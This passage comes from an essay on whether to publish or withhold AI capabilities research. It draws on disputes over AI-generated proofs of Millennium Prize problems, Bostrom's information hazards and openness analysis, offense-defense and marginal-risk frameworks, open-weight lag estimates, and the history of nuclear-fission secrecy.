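The Yang–Mills committee withheld the proof because its members first wanted to be convinced that it was correct, a reason that had little to do with danger or competition. OpenAI had already waited for its own check. Its model produced the written proof on September 9, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on October 16, according to a company statement that Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*.

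OpenAI had publicly announced the result, but while the proof was secret, nobody outside the committee could challenge it. Journals also review papers before publishing them, but they don't normally announce the conclusions first. The advisory group called for the immediate release of the proof.

On November 10 the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, about a million lines. It withheld the manuscript, which its members said they did "not claim to fully understand" (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). Within hours other groups were using AI to write explanations from the code, as Woit pointed out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. By then, withholding the manuscript did little except keep readers from OpenAI's own explanation. The committee later released the manuscript, citing the controversy.

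Woit also thinks OpenAI overstated the result. The prize problem is to show that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", which means that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first part. Woit argues that its proof establishes only "weak existence", meaning that it shows a series of approximations has some limit without establishing what the limit is like. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes such proofs.

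The committee, which included Jaffe, accepted that the proof had achieved the first part. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", though he guessed that a solution to the mass gap was "pretty far off". Their opinions count for a lot, but a milestone doesn't necessarily satisfy the prize's definition. Lean can't settle the disagreement because it checks only whether the steps are valid, and the disagreement is about which statement should count as "existence".

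OpenAI also claimed that its models had constructed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles and forces. After reading the released material, Woit objected in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. He also called the committee's assessment of this part highly incomplete. Readers could not have confidently raised the Higgs objection during the month of secrecy.

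### What mathematicians objected to

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the process that led to the results. Mathematicians can still check a proof without repeating its discovery, whereas in an experimental science this would be a reason to doubt the results. The main loss is that other researchers can't learn how to get similar results. The problem is older than the autumn's releases. Jim Portegies, a mathematician in Eindhoven, told Scientific American that commercial interest drives people working on AI proofs "behind closed doors". Google DeepMind, for example, announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three competition problems, but its methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

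Many of the papers are also very hard to read. Lee reported that a senior colleague tried to read OpenAI's solution to one of his favorite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The Fields medalists regard solving problems as only a means to understanding. In their letter, which Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes at length, they complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate new ideas or cite earlier work. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, later observed that OpenAI's results had led to far fewer seminars and collaborations than traditional breakthroughs do. A correct proof that nobody understands still establishes that a statement is true, which can save mathematicians from trying to disprove it, but it helps them little with the next problem.

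The most bitter dispute was over credit. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related equations, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They released their results hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI acknowledges that it began work on September 1 after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and that it later realized the rumor was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. The Straits Times reported that Buckmaster accused the company of seizing on the problem once word of the pair's work had spread and of copying their unusual approach. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data.

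OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before it was public. It said the proofs differed significantly and recognized the pair's priority on one of the related equations. But it could not rule out that "de-identified data", meaning users' data without their names, had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Outsiders can't check either statement without knowing what was in the training data. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) called this a problem of trust, since researchers may no longer feel safe using such tools for unpublished work.

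Even if OpenAI's denial is entirely true, a rumor was enough to start its effort. *Some thoughts on the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Tao's worry that mathematicians now have an incentive to stop sharing promising research directions. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University likewise fears that the releases have made mathematicians more secretive (Tom's Hardware, *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*). Strevens's contract, under which competitors share unfinished work, is much less attractive when a rival can assign 10,000 agents to follow up a hint the same day.

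The advisory group warned of a different kind of inequality. According to The Indian Express, it said companies could create a two-tier field by using their own unreleased models to advance faster than everyone else. Willison calculated that the text OpenAI's agents generated in the September effort would have cost about $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The true cost to OpenAI is unknown, but few mathematics departments could afford the public price. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions that the company has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, but the offer did not include the internal model.

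The group asked companies to stop testing proprietary models on advanced mathematical problems. OpenAI refused, saying it needed such tests to develop tools for mathematics and other sciences. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, accused OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" and urged mathematicians to stop working with it. Releasing the model would reduce the inequality more directly, but it could also spread dangerous abilities. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI with strong mathematical and hacking skills might defeat modern encryption, though the cryptographer Adam Back called such claims nonsense.

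Mathematicians also complained that the companies were using their field as advertising. The advisory group told the companies not to treat results as "marketing vehicles". One of its members, the Fields medalist Martin Hairer, warned that AI companies would try to bend whatever the group said to suit their public relations. OpenAI had said that it published the Navier–Stokes proof to report on the progress of its models, which is at least close to what its critics alleged. Alpöge faced the same suspicion because he announced his proof the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. He called the timing "horrible" and said that the cynical explanation was false.

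### What the proofs reveal about the models

A proof of a famous open problem is strong evidence of what the whole effort behind it could do, and here that effort included people, computing power and earlier research as well as a model. According to OpenAI, its staff gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents. They moved agents to the problem from other work once the model had solved a related one, then used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. Readers can't tell from the finished proof how much each of these contributed.

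Outsiders also can't tell how often the model fails. When OpenAI said in September that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, it didn't name them or say when it would publish the solutions. The October release was more informative because it gave the number of problems attempted. If each of the 372 groups solved one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded about 9 percent of the time. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, or lower, if some of those results contain undiscovered errors. OpenAI is also the only source for the figure of 4,000.

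The same gap exists for Claude. Alpöge said that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he did not say which version he had used. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the verified proof doesn't show that the public version of Claude could solve such a problem by itself, and that Alpöge gave no procedure that others could repeat. Verifying the proof can confirm the theorem, but it provides no evidence about how he and Claude divided the work.

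Outsiders generally need to use a model to test claims about its abilities, preferably on problems they have chosen themselves. Records of how the company used the model are a partial substitute. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts from its Navier–Stokes effort. The prompts could have shown how much guidance people gave the agents, but not whether the pair's drafts had helped to train the model.

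## How publishing capabilities research can raise or lower danger

Publishing a way to make AI systems more capable can put people in danger, but it can also help them protect themselves. If the researchers in the opening example publish their method for halving the cost of training, their paper could affect the danger in six ways.

| Route | What could happen | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by readers | A criminal group trains a model for fraud at half the cost | Raises it |
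| Faster progress for everyone | All developers reach the next level of capability sooner | Raises it if safety work falls behind |
| A closer race | Competitors catch up, and the leader feels unable to pause for safety work | Raises it |
| Better defense | A bank trains a fraud detector at half the cost | Lowers it |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent researchers find that the method makes models less reliable | Lowers it |
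| A wider spread of power | More organizations can afford to train strong models | Lowers the risk that one group dominates, but gives more people the means to do harm |

One paper can have all six effects, and people weigh them differently. Someone worried about fraud will look mainly at misuse and defense, while a person worried about losing control of very advanced AI will care more about the race.

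### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the risks of spreading true information by the form the information takes and the kind of harm that results.

Three of his six forms matter most for AI research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or perhaps a model's weights. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Showing that something is possible can be enough, as may have happened with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. An attention hazard comes from pointing to information that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so a warning about the most effective ones saves an attacker from having to search for them. The other three forms come from examples that people imitate, actions that reveal something about the person who takes them, and vivid presentations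 that stir up harmful states of mind.

Attempts at secrecy can create an attention hazard too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom counted the risk that a competitor will obtain a company's intellectual property as an information hazard. A company that fears for its profits therefore faces an information hazard, as does one that fears a pandemic. The police learning where a criminal lives is also a hazard for the criminal. When a developer withholds a paper as an information hazard, outsiders still need to ask who would be harmed.

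Most capabilities research fits better under what Bostrom called a development hazard, in which progress in a field gives people new abilities that lead to harm, whether or not they have an enemy or competitor. He did not estimate how common or serious these hazards are. He thought the best response was often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, and he warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

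### When others would find the result anyway

Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else would soon find the same result. Simple arithmetic shows how much this argument proves. Suppose others would find the result in *T* months, and that once they have it, it produces benefits worth *b* and harms worth *h* each month. Publishing now brings both forward by *T* months, so its first-order effect is

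*T* × (*b* − *h*).

Suppose publishing a result brings benefits worth 10 units and harms worth 4 units for each month until others would have found it themselves. If they would need three months, publishing gains 3 × (10 − 4) = 18 units. If they would need 36 months, it gains 216. If the harms were instead worth 14 units a month, publishing would lose 12 units in the first case and 144 in the second.

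How soon others would rediscover a result affects the size of the effect of publishing it, but not whether that effect is good or bad. If others will have the result in three months anyway, publishing it makes little difference, which weakens the case for publishing a beneficial result as much as the case for withholding a harmful one.

But the formula treats every harm as one that would have happened anyway, only later. This is reasonable for a fraud that takes place in March instead of June, but wrong for an irreversible catastrophe that people would otherwise have prevented. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance of such a catastrophe each month while the result is available and no defense exists, and that defenders will finish their work in 24 months whether or not the researchers publish.

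| | Others need 3 months | Others need 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit from publishing, by the formula | 18 units | 216 units |
| Months without a defense if the researchers publish | 24 | 24 |
| Months without a defense if they withhold | 21 | 0 |
| Added chance of catastrophe from publishing | 0.3% | 2.4% |

If others need 36 months to rediscover the result, withholding it removes the danger, because the defense is ready first. Publishing would then be worthwhile only if the catastrophe did less than about 9,100 units of harm, equal to 76 years of the result's benefits. If others need three months, the limit is about 51 years of benefits. A short rediscovery time reduces both the gain from publishing and the added risk, so it doesn't determine which is greater.

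The example assumes that defenders can prepare without seeing the result. If they can't start until it is public and still need 24 months, withholding it only postpones the same 24 months of danger. Secrecy reduces this risk only if someone can use the delay to prepare defenses.

The formula also treats each result separately, although results build on one another. For example, researchers might need each of ten methods to find the next, and outsiders might take three months to find each one if its discoverers kept it secret. Publishing one method would let outsiders reach the end of the series three months sooner, while publishing all ten would let them reach it as much as 30 months sooner. A researcher who considers one paper at a time could underestimate this total effect, because each publication seems to make almost no difference.

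Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore think researchers should disregard the possibility that another group will publish the same work, and instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This avoids the mistake in the series of ten, but a researcher can't decide for everyone else. If competitors are certain to publish, a company that withholds its paper gives up the credit and prevents very little harm. The rule is more convincing when other researchers are likely to follow it too.

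### How quickly AI capabilities spread

Nobody can observe how long a secret method would have stayed undiscovered, but the delay between closed models and open-weight models of similar ability is a rough substitute. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of overall capability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers had earlier taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

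The length of the lag depends on the test. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for them may run the models badly.

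An open-weight model can match an older closed model and still trail the newest. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, the same as GPT-5.4 had 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

The lag also measures how long developers take to match a capability, but the formula requires the time they take to find a particular method. They may reach the same score with a different method, or by distilling the closed model, without learning what its developer did. Or they may know the method but lack the chips to use it. The lag starts at the closed model's release, so if its developer had found the method a year earlier, a four-month lag would mean the secret lasted 16 months. On the other hand, a closed competitor may have found the method long before any open-weight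 developer did.

Four months is therefore a reasonable first guess for how long a released capability stays exclusive, but a poor guess for how long a particular method stays secret. The figure also comes from a period when some developers published their methods and staff moved between companies, so it might have been longer under complete secrecy.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe examined what determines whether a publication does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others prevent that misuse. They considered only deliberate misuse and left aside the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, so their analysis covers part of the decision about whether to publish.

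A publication helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have found the knowledge themselves. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it. If a paper showed how to halve the cost of training a large model, a petty fraudster still couldn't train one, and a well-funded intelligence agency might have found the method without help. A midsize criminal organization with some engineers could gain a lot.

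Which attackers a publication helps depends on what the researchers release. Weights and code mainly help attackers with less money or skill, while an original scientific insight can help even highly skilled groups, because few people could have reached it on their own.

Publication helps defenders most if they didn't already know of the problem, if it leads more people to work on a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to distribute. Flaws in ordinary software often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the software's maker first and publish later.

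People on both sides of the debate over releasing AI models have borrowed from computer security. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the weights of its larger GPT-2 models, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that the delay was futile. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model designed to write fake news, partly so that others could build defenses against it. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. He later said they were dangerous and gave this as a reason to publish his own team's model.

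Shevlane and Dafoe think software flaws are a poor analogy for much of AI, because people often use AI to exploit ordinary social habits. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognize one another by voice, a habit that nobody can patch. Warning everyone to be suspicious also has a drawback, since people may stop believing true information.

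Detecting AI-generated material is only a partial defense. Grover's developers found that their detector was worse at recognizing the fake articles that had already slipped past it, unless they trained it on many new examples. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Large technology companies would have to build many of the defenses, but they employ enough AI researchers to discover much of the relevant work themselves, so they learn less from publication than a small group of attackers does.

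Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does, though they did not measure how often. Their argument fits some kinds of misuse better than others. If somebody uses AI to find a flaw in a program, for instance, the program's maker can still patch it. A cheaper training method has so many uses that it may help attackers more in some, such as telephone fraud, and defenders more in others, such as software security.

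### Measuring the added risk

A model that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if the same explanation is in every library. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics of open weights often overlook this point. The paper calls on them to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools people already have. Those tools include closed models, since users can sometimes get around their safeguards.

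Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" compared seven earlier studies of misuse with its framework for assessing the added risk from open models, and found that six had not completed all the steps. Those six studies could still be right in their conclusions, but they did not by themselves show that open models had made society less safe.

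Kapoor and colleagues then examined two cases. In the first, someone uses a model to find flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first, so the added risk seemed low. In the second, people make sexual images of others without their consent, and open models had clearly made this problem worse. Users could adapt the models to depict a particular person, remove the safeguards and run them on a laptop or phone. Nobody could recall the models, although websites could still take down the images and the model versions built to make them.

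The February 2024 finding about software flaws rests on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. AI has become far more capable since then, so the finding is weak evidence about current models. Someone would have to repeat the six steps to learn whether it still holds.

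Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't reveal risks that nobody has thought of and doesn't weigh risks against benefits. Another difficulty is that evidence of added risk may appear only after a developer has released the weights, when it is too late to withdraw them. The choice of baseline can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If assessors compare each open model only with the previous one, every release may seem to add almost no risk, even if ten releases together add a great deal. Assessors can avoid this by also comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any open models existed.

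### Openness and the race to advanced AI

People who expect AI systems far more capable than today's worry about more than misuse. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered the effects of openness in the short term and around the arrival of such systems. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were publishing much of their latest work at the time, and he asked whether even more openness would be good for the world.

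Bostrom thought openness would probably speed up AI progress in the short term, because sharing existing techniques lets more people use them at almost no extra cost. The effect on research over several years is less clear, because companies may invest less if they can't profit from exclusive ideas. He found that a rule making every developer more open would have an ambiguous effect on progress, while one developer's voluntary decision to share would plausibly speed it up. Even voluntary sharing could slow progress in theory, since in one economic model, ideas given away for free discourage more commercial research than they replace. Bostrom expected faster progress to be beneficial on balance in the short term, despite dangers such as autonomous weapons and surveillance.

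Bostrom named two long-term problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people who control AI use it for the common good. Faster progress would leave less time to solve either, though it might also bring AI in time to prevent some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic. He thought a modest increase in openness would change the speed of progress only modestly, so he gave more weight to how openness would affect competition.

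If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a developer has built a very advanced system and needs another six months to make it safe. With a year's lead it can do the work and still be first, but if its lead is only three months, a less careful competitor may overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Adding competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the overall chance is about 10 percent with two competitors and 40 percent with ten.

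The open-weight lag suggests that this difficulty already exists. Open-weight models would probably have overtaken a leader that stopped for six months in early 2026, even though the leading companies kept most of their methods secret. Closed competitors might have overtaken it sooner. Secrecy may have lengthened the lead, but not enough to allow the pause in Bostrom's example.

Openness could also make the race less dangerous. Developers who believe they will share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. But they have to trust the winner's promise to share. Bostrom noticed that a developer could enjoy the early benefits of openness and then become secretive when the technology grew dangerous. It would lose little in the long term, since its early results would have spread by then anyway. A developer free to do that can't make a credible promise to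 share. OpenAI's retreat from its early commitments shows why competitors might doubt such a promise.

### Safety methods, goals and code

Bostrom's worry about the race applies to scientific ideas and source code, which help competitors build stronger systems. He thought openness about safety methods seemed "unambiguously good" as long as it didn't reveal too much else. Everyone is safer when a competitor's system is safer, so a developer that cares about safety has little reason to keep its safety methods secret.

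Outsiders may also contribute more to safety than to capability, since a developer takes longer to discover that it was too optimistic about safety than about capability. They might care more about public safety than the developer does. Bostrom added that the reverse is true for an unusually careful group, but warned that most groups will believe they are unusually careful.

He also favored openness about a project's goals and how its owners govern it. Projects with widely attractive goals would gain support, and competitors who thought they might benefit from a rival's success would have less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities would have more mixed effects. It would help governments and the public prepare, but it might also intensify the race, as one model of competing developers predicts.

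Some safety methods, such as RLHF, also make models more useful. Bostrom's reasoning therefore clearly supports the exception for safety methods only when they add little to capability, as with a test that reveals whether a model is deceptive.

### Present and future people

Bostrom's view of openness also depends on whose interests count. Nearly 1 percent of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, developing it a year earlier would save up to 1 percent of people alive now.

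Suppose that publishing a series of results would bring a technology soon enough to save 1 percent of the people alive today, but would also raise the chance of human extinction by half a percentage point. Someone who counts only people alive today would publish, because the expected loss is 0.5 percent of them, half the gain. Someone who also counts future people, and expects a hundred of them for every person alive now, would expect a loss equal to about half of today's population. A short delay would do those future people very little harm, since they could still enjoy the technology when they were born.

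People who agree about every consequence of publishing can still disagree about whether to publish, because they have different priorities. Some give priority to people alive now, as is common in everyday decisions. Others give priority to reducing the risk of extinction, as is common among people who study that risk. Bostrom thought that for the second group, openness about science and code looked worse the closer the AI race became. For the first group, a closer race might be desirable because the benefits would be more likely to be widely shared, and most people would be far better off with a small share of an enormous gain than with none.

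### Who holds the power

In a statement quoted by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, Yann LeCun argues that proprietary control of AI systems is a greater short-term danger than any catastrophe people imagine from the misuse of open ones. He predicts that AI systems will soon mediate "everyone's digital diet", and he thinks the benefits of openness for progress, safety, economic development and cultural diversity are overwhelming.

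Kapoor and colleagues develop this argument. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say or do. People who have a model's weights can make different choices, such as adapting it to a language or culture the developer neglected. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Scientists can repeat an old experiment even if the developer has withdrawn the model. And if thousands of products don't all depend on one model, a single flaw is less likely to affect them all.

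The strongest form of the argument for openness is that secrecy leaves dangerous abilities with the people who keep the secret. A company or government that alone controls very capable AI could use it to manipulate the public or entrench itself, and outsiders would be less likely to discover this and less able to resist. A fair comparison of openness and secrecy has to count misuse by insiders as well as misuse by the public.

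Openness doesn't distribute power evenly. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that the computation for training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. Few groups can spend that much. They also think open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power. CSET points out that many people who download a model lack the data or hardware to improve it.

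Bostrom used a simple model to show how secrecy favors large groups. In it, a developer must find three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each within a given time, or a 0.1 percent chance of finding all three. Ten researchers working together have a 65 percent chance of finding each idea and a 28 percent chance of finding all three, so the group is 276 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are public, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed.

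Openness gives small groups a better chance when progress depends on a new idea, but if it depends on more computing power, openness favors those who are already rich or in government. Bostrom observed that some people would prefer this to letting a single lucky laboratory decide the future, since governments and existing markets represent more of the population.

Bostrom was less confident than LeCun that many centers of power would be safe. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defense, every additional group that has it adds to the chance that somebody will use it. A large number of AI systems might not keep one another in check either, because developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw. Bostrom thought stronger global coordination might be needed, which could be democratic, and that it would be easier to arrange with fewer groups.

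LeCun worries more about the influence that a few companies could soon have than about catastrophes he considers imaginary. Bostrom gives those catastrophes enough weight that even a small increase in their probability matters. Evidence about current models could show whether they help people commit fraud or build weapons, but it would be less useful for judging which danger will be greater when AI systems are far more capable.

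### Guarding algorithmic secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, wants developers to be much more secretive. He predicted that AI systems would automate AI research and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the leading companies compared their security with ordinary technology startups' when they should have been preparing for full-scale espionage by China.

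Aschenbrenner thinks it is more urgent to protect training methods than model weights, whose theft is many people's main worry. The weights that matter most, he argues, belong to systems that don't exist yet, but researchers are developing the methods for building those systems now. A developer that secured its future models perfectly could still lose its lead if a competitor had already learned how to train an equivalent. Publishing those methods would let competitors learn them without having to steal them.

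His figures show why he values secrecy so highly. He equates a decade of progress in algorithms with at least a 100,000-fold improvement, so that one chip does the work of 100,000. At a steady pace, this is a factor of about 3.2 a year, and a four-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much computing power. If AI compresses the decade's progress into one year, the same lead is equivalent to having 46 times as much. A competitor could make up for the first disadvantage by buying 50% more chips, but hardly anyone could make up for the second.

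Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's claim about how soon such systems will arrive rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If progress never accelerates as Aschenbrenner predicts, ordinary secrets will stay as valuable as they are now, which is a lot to a company but much less to a country.

Bostrom's earlier discussion of military research raises a different objection. If a country can't keep new weapons secret for more than one generation, developing them faster doesn't lengthen its lead and only gives both sides more destructive weapons sooner. A leading country that wants to be safe may do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The same reasoning applies to AI. Better security makes a developer's lead last longer, but the lead reduces danger only if the developer uses some of it to slow down.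 A developer that guards its secrets and still races ahead loses the outside scrutiny that openness would bring, without gaining time for safety.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research could shorten the time it takes to rediscover an unpublished result. An inaccurate rumor was enough to set OpenAI's agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and the company announced a proof a week later. If agents can search for a training method as effectively, a competitor may need only a hint that the method exists, and withholding a paper will delay competitors less than it used to.

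AI can also help people use what others publish, as it did when outsiders set out to explain the Yang–Mills code. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, AI tools enlarge the Goldilocks zone by helping less skilled people apply a paper. They also shrink it at the upper end, because some skilled readers could now discover the result without the paper.

But OpenAI's agents ran on a model that no competitor had. AI may therefore speed up rediscovery much more for the leader than for its competitors. Suppose a result takes a human team 30 months to rediscover, and AI makes research ten times faster. If every developer has this AI, the result stays secret for only three months, though the field makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. If only the leader has it, competitors still need 30 months, during which the leader can do 300 months' worth of research.

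The open-weight lag doesn't yet show either pattern clearly. It was three months in Epoch AI's earlier estimate and four in its estimate for early 2026, too small a change to be strong evidence that the leaders are pulling away. The lag also compares only released models, so if the leaders already use much better systems inside their companies, their true advantage is larger than the lag indicates.

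The value of secrecy depends on who has AI systems that can do research. If competitors have systems of similar quality, a developer that withholds a method delays them only briefly and loses the scrutiny that publication would bring. If only that developer has such systems, the method may stay secret for years, which would give the developer more time for safety work and more power over everyone else.

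## What happened in nuclear physics, cryptography and pathogen research

Researchers in other fields have already had to decide whether to withhold dangerous work. Physicists debated withholding theirs just before the Second World War, American officials asked cryptographers to consider it in the 1970s, and biologists argued about it after two laboratories altered a bird flu virus in 2011. Some researchers objected each time, and enough records are now public to judge some of what secrecy achieved.

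### Szilard's appeal and Joliot-Curie's refusal

In the early 1930s Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more. Nobody had yet shown that it was possible, but he feared that it would lead to a bomb and wanted it kept secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. They also wrongly suspected that he had taken out the patent to make money rather than to prevent harm.

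News that uranium nuclei could split reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if the splitting released enough neutrons, and Szilard guessed that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris was investigating this. On February 2 he wrote to Joliot-Curie that American physicists might propose secrecy, and that he would send a cable if they did. But Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the idea. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Paris about his uranium research and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. The French team assumed Szilard had given up, and in March they published their finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

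Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia University had meanwhile found the same thing. As they finished writing their papers, German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay printing. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Like Galileo's anagram, the plan would have established who was first without making the results public.

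Two prominent British physicists promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that the secret could be kept. Joliot-Curie refused. He first replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported related work in February. Szilard explained that this work concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot-Curie's second reply was to publish at once.

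Joliot-Curie's team later recalled several reasons for continuing to publish. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and the team thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact not to publish, proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected manuscripts circulating in four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

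The reasons about credit and money have the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma in Strevens's account of sharing, except that here cooperating meant staying silent. Szilard replied that if the Americans kept withholding their results, they would know what the French had found while the French would know nothing of theirs, and Joliot-Curie would have to agree to withhold his. Fermi was not convinced, and after the French refused, the Columbia physicists published too.

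In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. Weart considers this a disastrous failure for Szilard. The Columbia group reached the basic result within weeks of the French, but according to Weart these were the only two groups doing such an experiment at the time, and both would have belonged to the pact. The secret could therefore have lasted much longer than a few weeks, until somebody outside the pact repeated the work.

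### The review committee of 1940

Szilard asked the American government to organize secrecy, but it left the matter to the scientists. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was about to be printed. Szilard knew this was a large sacrifice for someone who had not yet made a name, and he suggested a special fund to pay young physicists who gave up publication.

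Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep a new measurement of carbon secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to do so. Louis Turner of Princeton also delayed a paper predicting that a reactor could produce the element later named plutonium. Then, in June, *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process Turner described but hadn't seen its connection with nuclear energy. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication.

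Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used the protests to win support for a more general system. He wrote to journal editors on behalf of a National Research Council committee, asking them to send him papers about nuclear fission before printing them. The committee released the harmless papers and showed the sensitive ones only to a few researchers. Breit told authors he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Editors and leading physicists agreed, and within weeks the system covered all American research on fission, without a law or government participation. After Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues discovered plutonium, they sent two letters to *Physical Review*, and the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

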